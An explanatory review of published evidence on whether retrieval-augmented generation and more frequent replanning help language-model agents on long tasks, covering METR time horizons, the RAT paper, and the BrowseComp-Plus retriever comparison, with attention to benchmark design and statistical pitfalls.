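# Retrieval-augmented generation and planning frequency in long language-model tasks: the evidence so far

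## Long tasks, retrieval and replanning: the basic ideas

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It works as an agent when software lets it run commands, search files or browse the web, and feeds each result back into its input so that it can choose the next action. Agents now take on jobs that need hundreds of actions, and an early mistake can spoil all the later work that depends on it. Developers commonly use two remedies. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching an outside collection of documents and adding what is found to the model's input before it answers. Replanning means having the agent write a plan of several future steps and revise it as the work goes on, and planning frequency is how often it does so. Both remedies use extra computation and can cause mistakes as well as prevent them, so neither is certain to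 help on a long job.

### What makes a task long

In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish three properties that people conflate in casual talk. A task's horizon is the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions needed to get from the starting state to completion. A model's context length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can take in at one time. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, in which information available at one step or session is still available some steps or sessions later.

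Long tasks, large context windows and long-term memory can each occur without the others. An agent can work through a thousand steps in a small context if software summarizes old results and discards the originals, though this may discard something the agent will need. A model that can take in many books at once has no long-term memory if every session starts blank. A chatbot that stores its user's preferences has long-term memory even if nobody gives it a long task.

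The steps of a long task also have to depend on one another. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work. Searching ten million words for a fact is not a long task either. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

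The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop, the tools and the memory. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. Retrieval and replanning are both usually parts of the harness, so people have high hopes for them, but their effects are also hard to separate from those of the other parts.

### How long a task models can finish

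METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. It then runs each model on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon may itself work for only a few minutes. Human hours also don't convert reliably into agent steps, because agents often write code in one attempt that a person would reach by trial and error.

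*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays reporting by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

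The trend is more certain than the exact lengths. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the test set then had few tasks that long; the November update added much longer ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the statistics to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found across 228 tasks and 26 systems that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time people need goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much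 easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

All of this concerns tasks with a checkable answer. For its update, METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

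Company data also show shorter task lengths. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents finished, without help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which reports these figures, adds that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the rise may reflect better choices about what to delegate. The gap between benchmarks and company data widens at a stricter standard of reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that a projection from benchmark scores, 26.7 hours at 80% success, is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's internal data. Naam considers the objection that some delegated tasks may be impossible for anyone, which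 would sharply lower an 80% figure. Still, the same generation of models can complete week-long benchmark tasks and be dependable only on office work of about a quarter of an hour.

### How errors add up

The usual explanation for failure on long tasks is that more steps give more chances for a mistake. Suppose a task has n steps, each step independently succeeds with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing correctly is then pⁿ.

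| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 99.5% | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

An agent that errs once in a hundred steps finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Halving its error rate raises that to 61%. On a ten-step task, the same improvement raises success only from 90% to 95%, so a remedy that looks trivial on short questions could matter a great deal on long tasks. Halving the error rate also roughly doubles the number of steps the agent can complete with a given chance of success.

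A remedy can also cause new errors that cancel or outweigh its benefit. Suppose an agent makes errors on 1% of steps, and a remedy prevents half of them but confuses the agent, causing new errors on another 0.5% of steps. The error rate is still 1%, so the remedy has added work without improving the result. If it instead causes new errors on 1% of steps, the error rate rises to 1.5% and success over 100 steps falls to about 22%.

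The figures above show that real agents do not follow this model closely. Under pⁿ, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. OpenAI's 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks should therefore fall to about 21% on tasks twice as long, but the company reported 35%. For March, the same calculation predicts 5%, and the reported figure was 13%. This is not a clean test, because researchers may hand over long tasks more selectively, but it fits the idea that failures cluster in certain tasks rather than occur at random. METR has more direct evidence from GPT-5, a model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its errors were independent, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. When an agent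 fails a task every time, it probably lacks something the task requires. If what it lacks is a fact, retrieval could allow it to succeed every time.

Dependence between steps can also cause a task to fail. An agent that misreads a requirement at step 3 may carry out the next ninety steps without error and still deliver the wrong result.

Agents can also repair their errors. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine errors in ten before they do harm, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it finishes 100 steps 90% of the time. How often agents manage this depends on what reveals the error. In the studies that Chen and colleagues review, models that correct their reasoning without an outside check do not reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. In one comparison from 2025, GPT-3.5 got 66% of its first answers right and repaired 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest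 of the three models got 94% right and repaired only 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that strong models make fewer but deeper mistakes. However, GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and three models are weak evidence for a trend. Chen and colleagues report better results when something external exposes the error, such as a check of several candidate answers against one another. Retrieval and replanning can both prompt this kind of repair, since a document may contradict the agent's belief and a failed action may show that the plan was wrong.

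### Retrieval, from document to answer

Suppose an agent has to update a company's program to use a new version of a software library, and the library's functions changed after the model's training ended. The documentation is thousands of pages long. Retrieval finds the few relevant paragraphs and gives them to the model as follows.

1. Software splits the documents into passages, often a few hundred words each.
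2. It builds an index, a data structure that makes the passages quick to search.
3. Someone or something supplies a query. This may be the user's question as it stands, or a search phrase that the model writes.
4. The retriever scores passages against the query and ranks them.
5. The harness inserts the top few, perhaps five or ten, into the model's input next to the question, and the model writes its answer with that text in view.

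Retrievers rank passages in two main ways. BM25, a formula that predates language models, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. Rare words in the collection count for more, each repetition of a word adds less, and long passages get no advantage for containing more words. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn each passage and query into a vector, a long list of numbers. The network is trained to place texts on the same subject close together, and the passages whose vectors are nearest the query's rank highest. BM25 is good at matching exact names and error codes but will miss a passage about "deprecated" functions when the query has "removed". Dense retrieval can match passages despite such differences in wording, but it may confuse two functions with similar descriptions.

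Each stage of retrieval can lose the needed fact. Splitting a document may separate a warning from the function it applies to. A vague query may bring up the tutorial instead of the reference page. Inserting more passages raises the chance of including the right one, but also adds more useless text.

In single-pass retrieval, the system searches once, before the model answers. This works well when the question already contains the words needed to find its answer. It often cannot work well on a long task, because the agent does not yet know what it will need. For example, the error message that shows which page it needs may appear only at step 40. In agentic retrieval, the model decides as it works when to search, what to search for and when to stop. It can read one result, learn a name from it and search for that name. Developers also train models to search through reinforcement learning,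 in which training rewards successful attempts. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agents that reason by acting, list Search-R1 and DeepRetrieval among the systems trained this way. Agentic retrieval takes more steps, and each added search can go wrong.

The case for retrieval is strongest when an agent fails because it lacks a fact, such as a recent change, the contents of a private document, or a detail too rare for the model to have learned. An agent can't work out the new name of a renamed function by reasoning alone. The case against retrieval is that surplus text can make a model less reliable. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models use information in the middle of a long input less reliably than information at its ends, and that an agent's memory becomes less dependable as irrelevant past sessions accumulate around the relevant one, long before the store is full.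 Outdated text also causes errors. In a benchmark where later information revised earlier facts, seven systems, including long-context models, RAG and special memory designs, averaged 27.9% accuracy. The findings on irrelevant sessions and revised facts come from stores of an agent's own history, so they apply to document collections only by analogy, though a folder holding three versions of the same manual poses much the same problem.

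### From one plan to a plan before every action

Most agents today run some version of a loop called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The model writes a thought, takes an action, reads what the environment returns (the observation), and repeats. In the library example, the model might write that the failing test points to the date functions, run a command that opens the file, and read the file's contents. Chen and colleagues describe ReAct as an alternative to acting without written reasoning, and note that the loop has become so standard that hardly anyone now studies it in its own right.

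Liu and colleagues write the loop as a product of two probabilities:

π(z, a | h) = π_reason(z | h) × π_exec(a | h, z)

Here h is the history so far, z is the thought and a is the action. The model samples a thought given the history, then an action given the history and the thought. Each observation is added to the history, so the model can use it when generating the next thought.

The formula leaves open how far ahead the agent plans. In single-step planning, the agent picks only its next action and reasons afresh after each result, as plain ReAct does. In full-horizon planning, it writes out the whole sequence before carrying out the first action. The planning interval, which is the number of actions between one plan and the next, describes the range between these two. A 100-step task has 10 plans at an interval of 10 and 100 plans at an interval of 1. An interval of 1 can still differ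 from single-step planning, because the agent may write a complete new plan before every action and use only its first line. Other agents have no fixed interval and replan when an action fails or when a defined signal appears, such as a result that contradicts the plan.

The argument for frequent planning is that a plan made at the start helps only as long as its assumptions hold. Suppose each action has a 5% chance of revealing something that breaks the plan. The plan then has a 60% chance of still being good after 10 actions and a 36% chance after 20. If the chance per action is 0.1%, the plan has a 98% chance of lasting 20 actions, so there is little to revise. By this reasoning, the right interval between plans depends on how predictable the environment is. Chen and colleagues agree, but they say a clean test of this is still missing. They also cite one comparison, on tool calls over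 data, in which planning ahead did as well as reasoning at each step.

One drawback of frequent planning is the computation it takes. Say each action adds 500 tokens to the record, and the agent rereads the whole record whenever it plans. Over 100 actions, planning before every action means reading about 2.5 million tokens for the plans alone, while planning once every ten actions means reading about 225,000. Harnesses can store and reuse part of this computation, which reduces the total but doesn't change how it grows with the length of the task.

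Instability may be the worse problem. Every new plan is another chance to make a mistake, and a plan that differs from the last one can leave work half done. An agent that starts converting the library's date functions one way and switches to another at the next step may leave the program in a state that fits neither plan. Agents that commit to a plan early act more coherently but adapt less well to surprises than agents that delay commitment. Researchers working with the survival game Crafter have expressed this tradeoff as a cost-benefit formula.

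### What a fair test needs

To learn whether a remedy works, an experimenter has to run the same model in the same harness with and without it. But a new system often includes a newer model, better instructions and extra tools, and its designers compare it with somebody else's older agent. The usual way to avoid this problem is an ablation, which removes or changes one part and leaves the rest alone. For retrieval, a useful extra condition inserts irrelevant passages of the same length, which separates the effect of the facts from the effect of a longer input. For planning frequency, only the interval should change, while the form of the plan and the instructions for writing it stay the same.

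Experimenters most easily neglect the requirement to compare agents at equal computation. An agent that searches or replans reads and writes more tokens, and using more tokens helps by itself. For example, an agent might solve 40% of tasks, and a remedy might raise that to 55% while doubling token use. Letting the original agent try twice would use about as many tokens as the remedy and solve 1 − 0.6², or 64%, if attempts are independent and an automatic check can recognize a correct result. Attempts on the same task are rarely independent, as the GPT-5 results show, so the true figure for two tries would be lower, but finding out how much lower requires a measurement at equal token use. Experimenters can fix one token budget for every condition, or report success at several budgets so that readers can compare conditions at the same budget. The count has to include the planner's calls and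 the text that retrieval inserts.

Small effects are hard to detect with small test sets. With 100 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the measured rate in each condition has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two separately sampled conditions has a standard error of about 7. A gain of 5 points is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement. Using the same tasks in both conditions and running each task several times reduces the uncertainty.

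Another risk of retrieval is that the text available to the agent may contain the answer. A well-known example is SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs that users reported in public software projects. Chen and colleagues describe an audit of the repairs counted as successful. In 32.67% of them, the fix was already in the bug report or its comments, and another 31.08% passed only because the tests were too weak to catch a wrong repair. Excluding those cases lowered one leading system's success rate from 12.47% to 3.97%.

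## Retrieval at every reasoning step: code, mathematics and Minecraft plans

Single-pass retrieval searches before the model has worked out what information it needs. An alternative is to search again at each reasoning step. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022) introduced an early method for doing this, IRCoT, for questions that need several facts in sequence, such as when the director of a certain film was born. Its searches draw on the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning written out before the answer. Once the model has written the director's name, the next search can include it.

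In *RAT* (Retrieval Augmented Thoughts), Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the broader claim that retrieval at every step helps with long reasoning in general, including writing code, solving mathematics problems and planning in the video game Minecraft. The paper came out in March 2024 and used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and CodeLlama-7b, a small open model for programming. All three predate reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before they answer.

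### How RAT revises a draft

RAT works in five stages:

1. The model reads the task and writes a draft chain of thought with n steps.
2. For step i, RAT builds a query from the task, the steps it has already revised and the draft of step i.
3. The retriever searches a collection of documents with that query.
4. The model rewrites steps 1 to i with the retrieved text in view.
5. RAT adds the draft of step i + 1 and repeats the process until it reaches the end.

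In symbols:

Qᵢ = ToQuery(I, T′₁:ᵢ₋₁, Tᵢ)

T′₁:ᵢ ~ p(· | I, T′₁:ᵢ₋₁, Tᵢ, Rᵢ)

Here, I is the task, Tᵢ is the draft of step i, T′ marks revised steps, Qᵢ is the query, Rᵢ is the retrieved text and p is the model. The query leaves out the later draft steps because RAT has not yet revised them and they may contain errors. For a Minecraft plan, the revised steps are the final answer. For code and essays, the model then writes the full program or text from them.

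Minecraft suits this method because players make most items from other items, by fixed recipes. A player chops trees for logs, cuts the logs into planks, and uses four planks to make a crafting table, which is needed to make tools. GPT-3.5 wrongly listed four blocks of wood for the table instead. It made the same mistake when it used ordinary chain of thought to plan how to obtain a golden apple. In step 1 of that plan, the player collects four logs, and in step 2 the player turns them directly into a crafting table, which the game doesn't allow. Later the player makes a pickaxe without the required sticks, and at the end combines an apple with a bucket of water instead of gold.

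Suppose RAT starts from that draft. Its search for step 1 finds the page on logs, and the step can stay as it is. The query for step 2 contains the task, the checked first step and the faulty instruction about the table. This query retrieves the recipe for planks, and the model corrects the step before going on to the pickaxe. In the golden-apple plan that RAT actually produced, step 2 cuts the four logs into 16 planks and step 3 makes sticks. Wang and colleagues list the page behind each of the plan's 13 steps, and nearly every page describes the item needed for that step. They report that a single search on the whole task finds only the page for the last step.

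The finished plan still has mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that it smelts iron without first making a furnace. The faulty recipe is gone, but the plan also no longer includes a step for making a crafting table, which it calls for three times.

### The gains and the losses

The Minecraft test had 100 tasks, and a text simulator checked whether each plan could run. GSM8K is a set of school-level math word problems, and GSM-Hard uses the same problems with larger numbers. HumanEval has 164 exercises, each requiring one short Python function, and its scores here are the share solved in a single attempt. "Ordinary RAG" searches once, with the task as the query.

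| Method | Minecraft plans that run (GPT-4) | GSM8K (GPT-3.5) | GSM-Hard (GPT-3.5) | HumanEval (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 19.3% | 65.9% | 51.3% | 57.3% |
| Chain of thought | 49.3% | 63.8% | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| Ordinary RAG, 1 passage | 31.0% | 61.8% | 51.3% | 61.1% |
| Ordinary RAG, 5 passages | 33.0% | 61.8% | 56.8% | 62.8% |
| RAT | 76.7% | 71.4% | 67.3% | 69.3% |

The largest gain is in Minecraft, where the success rate roughly quadrupled, from about 19% to 76.7%. The paper reports this as "2.96 times", which is the increase divided by the starting rate. Chain of thought alone, with no outside facts, raised the rate to 49.3%, accounting for 30 of the 57 points gained. The remaining 27 points are still a big improvement. If every plan had 13 steps and errors were independent, the rise from 49.3% to 76.7% would mean that the share of correct steps rose from 94.7% to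 98.0%.

Human judges also preferred RAT's essays, and they rated ordinary RAG slightly below a direct answer. RAT's gains in code were less consistent. On MBPP+, a set of beginner-level Python tasks with extra tests, CodeLlama's score fell from 41.2% to 39.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models are worse at using the text in their input, but GPT-3.5 also fell, from 60.8% to 59.3%, on MBPP, the version with fewer tests. Each fall is about three problems out of 164, so both may be due to chance.

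The mathematics results are the best-known sign in this paper that retrieval can do harm, but they are weak evidence. Ordinary RAG lowered the GSM8K score from 65.9% to 61.8%. With only about 200 test problems, that is a difference of eight problems, and its standard error is nearly 5 percentage points. The baseline may also come from a different set of problems. Every other GSM8K and GSM-Hard score in the paper corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 199, but the direct GSM8K score, 65.85%, does not, and it matches 108 out of 164 exactly. On GSM-Hard, ordinary RAG did no harm, and with five passages it helped.

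The paper's table also makes the direction of these effects hard to see. Its percentage changes are labelled as relative to the direct answer, but in the mathematics column each row's change is relative to the row above. Ordinary RAG with one passage is therefore listed as a 4.17% improvement, although its average over the two sets was lower than the direct answer's. Because of the same error, the abstract gives RAT's gain in mathematics as 16.96% when it is 18.4%.

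All of these tasks are short by present standards. A HumanEval solution is one function, and a GSM8K problem takes a handful of arithmetic steps. A Minecraft plan has perhaps a dozen steps, but the model writes all of them before the first action, so it cannot use what happens in the game to correct a wrong recipe, as an agent that replans while playing could. RAT therefore provides evidence about long chains of reasoning, but little about tasks that last several hours and in which each result changes what to do next.

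### The extra revision passes

Wang and colleagues ran two ablations on coding problems, and the scores match GPT-3.5's. The first varied the search query. On HumanEval, the model solved 50.6% of problems when the query was the question, 53.9% when it was the whole draft, and 59.2% with RAT's changing queries. On a version of HumanEval with 80 times as many tests, the figures were 48.2%, 51.3% and 56.3%.

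The second ablation compared revising the whole draft at once with revising it step by step. Plain chain of thought scored 47.3%, all-at-once revision 57.3% and stepwise revision 59.2%. Retrieval at every step, RAT's distinctive feature, thus added 1.9 points, or about three problems. The paper describes all-at-once revision in nearly the same terms as the first ablation's whole-draft query, yet their scores are 3.4 points apart. Either the two conditions differ in a way the paper leaves out, or chance can produce differences larger than 1.9 points.

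A more serious problem is that neither ablation has the model revise its draft without retrieval. RAT gives the model far more work than competing methods do. For a 13-step plan, the model writes one draft, 13 queries and 13 revisions. Each revision starts again from step 1, so the model writes 104 steps, eight times as many as with plain chain of thought. The revision prompt for the essay tasks also tells the model to check the answer, fix errors and add missing details. Those instructions could improve the answer even if the retrieved text were useless. In the later workshop version of the paper, Wang and colleagues say that retrieval lets RAT verify each step without human labels, but they did not add a test of revision without retrieval.

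The GSM-Hard results give reason to suspect that the extra revision passes, rather than the retrieved text, produced the gains. The model solved these problems by writing a program, and Python did the arithmetic. GSM-Hard's larger numbers therefore require no more knowledge than GSM8K does, yet RAT gained 16 points on GSM-Hard and 5.5 on GSM8K. The retrieved text came from a library of programming notebooks, which is unlikely to supply missing facts about word problems. On the other hand, the studies reviewed by Chen and colleagues suggest that revision without an outside check does not reliably help. The Minecraft gains are the hardest to explain by revision alone, because the game's recipes are arbitrary and GPT-4 can't deduce a recipe it never learned.

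*ThinkRetrieve* (Singh, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind for a related method, which inserts a solved example into the model's reasoning each time the model stops to answer. The baseline was telling the same model to keep thinking. Both had the same limit of about 22,500 tokens, and the text of the examples counted against it. The tests covered five small reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B rose from about 22% to 35.6%, a gain of four problems averaged over three runs. Relevant examples also beat randomly chosen ones for every model and benchmark, so the gain did not come only from pausing to read an example.

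ThinkRetrieve provides better evidence than RAT that retrieval during reasoning can improve mathematics, though it retrieves worked solutions rather than facts. Some of its margins are inflated because long thinking had lowered the baseline scores. On GSM8K, one model fell from 83% to 52% when it had to keep thinking, while ThinkRetrieve scored 84%, so stopping the model early would have worked nearly as well. The library was also unusually similar to the test problems. Singh and colleagues removed every example whose similarity to a test problem was above 0.90, but for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the remaining examples still had an average similarity of 0.866. They also tested examples whose answers differed from the correct one and concluded that copied answers did not explain the gains. However, few people have 300,000 solved problems this similar to the ones they need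 to solve.

### Answers in the code library

RAT's code library held 452,000 pairs of text and code from GitHub notebooks. HumanEval and MBPP were public well before 2024, so some notebooks could have contained solutions to their problems. Wang and colleagues used an existing filtering method to remove exact matches and snippets that were too similar to the test problems. They do not report how much they removed or how this changed the scores.

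The RAT paper also reports that training a version of CodeLlama on the same library lowered its HumanEval score from 40.9% to 29.0%, while RAT raised it to 45.7%. This is some evidence against contamination, because training on a library full of answers might be expected to help. But the training could have hurt the model in other ways, for example by getting it used to the loose style of notebooks. A model may also fail to memorize a solution that appears once among 452,000 pairs, whereas a retriever is designed to find such a match. The experiment makes widespread contamination less likely but does not rule out a few leaked solutions, and three are enough to account for the benefit of stepwise revision.

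### When a single search lowers mathematics scores

*Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (Shakya, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence of harm. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was given the results of one search before it began to reason, its score on GSM8K fell from 82.1% to 75.8%. The drop is about 83 of the 1,319 problems, far too many to be due to chance. On MATH-500, the score fell from 44.2% to 42.4%, a drop of nine problems that could be due to chance.

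They also tested a version in which the model chose when to search, which raised GSM8K to 83.2% and MATH-500 to 50.6%. In one problem, the model had to factor x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4. Without retrieval, it assumed that x⁴ + 4 could not be factored further. When it could search, it looked up the identity x⁴ + 4 = (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2) and got the answer right.

However, such cases don't explain the higher average. The model searched on 38.8% of the MATH-500 problems, and Shakya and colleagues count 25 problems on which retrieval helped and 25 on which it hurt. The net gain of 32 problems must therefore have come from problems where the model never searched, perhaps because of the new instructions. Shakya and colleagues emphasize that the model was 63.7% accurate when it chose not to search, compared with 44.2% for plain chain of thought, but the first figure covers mostly easier problems and the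 second covers all of them. The model searched on 14% of the easiest problems and 60% of the hardest. On the hardest problems, it did slightly worse than plain chain of thought.

Better retrieval does not necessarily solve this. In *MathNet* (2026), similar problems chosen by experts helped more than those found by a dense retriever, but the test had only 35 problems and the gains varied between models. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) used 210 problems and added a condition with deliberately bad retrieval. With ideal examples, the model solved 10 of the 64 problems it had failed without help but failed 13 of the 146 it had solved, a net loss of three. The deliberately bad examples gave the same net loss. The main reason seems to be that there was little to improve. About 31% of the answers ran out of space, and the model solved nearly every problem it had room to finish.

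Retrieval matters much more when mathematics depends on exact names. Aria is an agent that translates mathematical statements into a form a computer can check. To do this, it needs the names of definitions in Mathlib, a large library. In *Aria* (2025), turning off retrieval lowered the agent's success rate from 69% to 61% on one set of problems, and from 42.9% to zero on a harder set of conjectures. Without search, the model invented definitions and then judged them to be real. Reflecting on its own work made up for part of the loss on the first set, but could not supply the missing names on the second.

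### RAT and reasoning models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of RAT on code, mathematics or Minecraft with a reasoning model. Research has largely moved on to agentic retrieval, including agents trained with reinforcement learning to search. ThinkRetrieve cites RAT but does not use it as a baseline.

*CheckRLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication. It reports results for a method called RAT, run with the reasoning model QwQ-32B on five sets of factual questions. RAT averaged 30.5, compared with 21.8 for no retrieval and 31.6 for a single search. Search-o1, which lets the model search while it reasons and condenses the results before inserting them, averaged 41.5. RAT beat the single search on MuSiQue, whose questions require the most steps, but did worse or about the same on the other sets. RAT's poor result is doubtful because the paper's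 citation for the method is to an unrelated system of the same name that predicts clicks on advertisements. Factual questions also differ from the tasks on which RAT did best.

Earlier stepwise retrieval also has a mixed record. *KAG-Thinker* (2025) reports that, with a 7-billion-parameter model, its system beat IRCoT by an average of 22.6 points and ordinary RAG by 14.8. IRCoT therefore trailed ordinary RAG, which searches once, by almost 8 points. A single search can also lower a reasoning model's score. In *WebThinker* (2025), QwQ-32B averaged 9.6% on its own on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and 7.2% with standard RAG.

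Xu and colleagues found it more promising to change as little of the reasoning as possible. In their system, CheckRLM, a second model picks out factual claims from each paragraph of reasoning, looks them up and corrects only what is wrong. CheckRLM averaged 45.4 when the checker was Llama-3.3-70B, which is larger than the model doing the reasoning. With smaller checkers, it averaged between 37.8 and 40.5, well above a single search but below Search-o1. Checking during the reasoning worked better than checking at the end. Scores dropped when the checker also inserted summaries of what it had found. If a search found nothing relevant, the checker tended to write that the documents contained no useful information, which sometimes led the reasoning model to treat the question as unanswerable and give up.

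## Search agents with better and worse retrievers: BrowseComp-Plus

RAT changed both the retrieved text and the number of revisions, so we can't tell from its scores how much the retrieved text contributed. A cleaner test is to change only the retriever for an agent answering questions that take dozens of searches. In August 2025, *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues) ran this test on ten agents. All ten answered more questions correctly with the better retriever, and GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1%.

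### A question that takes many searches

BrowseComp, published in 2025, is a set of 1,266 questions about obscure facts. The questions were written to be hard for people and models to answer, but each has a short answer that is easy to check.

One question describes a World Cup match played between 2018 and 2023 and asks for the name of the losing team's assistant coach. There were five goals, and one side won by a single goal. The players took 29 shots and committed 22 fouls, 13 of them by the losing team. The video referee checked one goal in the first half, and the man of the match scored twice. An agent has to identify the match before it can look for the coach.

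*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Tongyi-DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter agent. A second model supervised the agent and could suggest searches.

1. The agent worked out that the score was 3–2 and searched for "22 fouls", "3-2" and "World Cup". It got general pages, such as the Wikipedia article on the 1982 tournament.
2. It added "2022" to the query. Three of the five results were pages it had already seen.
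3. The supervising model suggested a query that named Ghana, South Korea and the 2022 World Cup. All five results were relevant.
4. By step 12 the agent had the right name, Sergio Costa of South Korea, but it was still searching for proof of the video referee's check. That search returned nothing new.
5. The supervising model ended the search at step 16.

Without supervision, the same agent took 33 steps to give the same answer.

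### Replacing the web with a fixed collection

Agents normally answer BrowseComp questions by searching the live web through a commercial search service. The web changes daily, and the service does not disclose how it ranks pages. If one agent scores higher than another, the cause may be a better model, a better search service or a new page. Researchers also can't measure how much of the evidence an agent found, because nobody has listed which pages contain it.

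Chen and colleagues therefore built a fixed collection. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it search the web for pages that supported every clue. It failed for 124 questions, and for another 137 it cited at least one page that the researchers could not download. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passage that supported each clue and, when evidence was missing, searched for it themselves for at least 20 minutes before giving up on a question. This left 830 questions.

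The researchers also added distractors, which are pages that look relevant but don't help. They had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, ran these through Google, and kept the results. The final collection has 100,195 documents, averaging about 5,200 words. A typical question has six evidence documents, about three of which contain the answer, and 76 distractors.

The 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus are probably easier than the full BrowseComp set, because the filtering removed questions whose evidence was hard to find even for someone who knew the answer. Scores on BrowseComp-Plus are therefore not estimates of scores on BrowseComp.

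### Changing only the retriever

Each search returned five documents, cut to their first 512 tokens. The agents used either BM25, which matches words, or Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a dense retriever with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 judged whether the final answers were correct.

| Agent | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with dense retriever | Searches with BM25 | Searches with dense retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
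| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7% | 42.9% | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Search-R1-32B | 3.9% | 10.4% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

GPT-5's gain is 118 questions, about six times the standard error of the difference, which is too large to attribute to chance. Extra work by the agent doesn't explain it either, since GPT-5 searched less with the dense retriever and the cost of running the model fell from $400 to $361. Those figures exclude the cost of the retriever, which has to process the whole collection once and then every query.

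GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, which searched about ten times per question, gained more than 20 points from a better retriever. GPT-5 and o3 gained 14, perhaps because they could already make up for poor results by searching again. Qwen3-32B and Search-R1 gained only about 7, since an agent that searches once or twice benefits little from a better retriever.

Chen and colleagues also tested the retrievers without an agent, running one search with the whole question as the query. The top 100 results contained 4.7% of the evidence documents with BM25 and 47.7% with the dense retriever. When GPT-5 wrote its own queries for BM25, its 23 searches returned at most 116 documents but found 61.7% of the evidence, 13 times as much as the single search. With the dense retriever, GPT-5 found 79.0%, 1.7 times as much as the single search. This is strong evidence that agentic retrieval works better than single-pass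 retrieval on questions of this kind, and the advantage is largest when the retriever is weak.

How much an agent benefits from search also depends on how long it reasons. The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. With the dense retriever, the 20-billion-parameter version answered 13.4% of questions correctly with about two searches per question on the low setting, and 34.6% with 24 on the high setting. A better retriever can replace some of this effort. The 120-billion-parameter version scored 24.9% on the low setting with the dense retriever and 23.7% on the medium setting with BM25, where it made more than four times as many searches.

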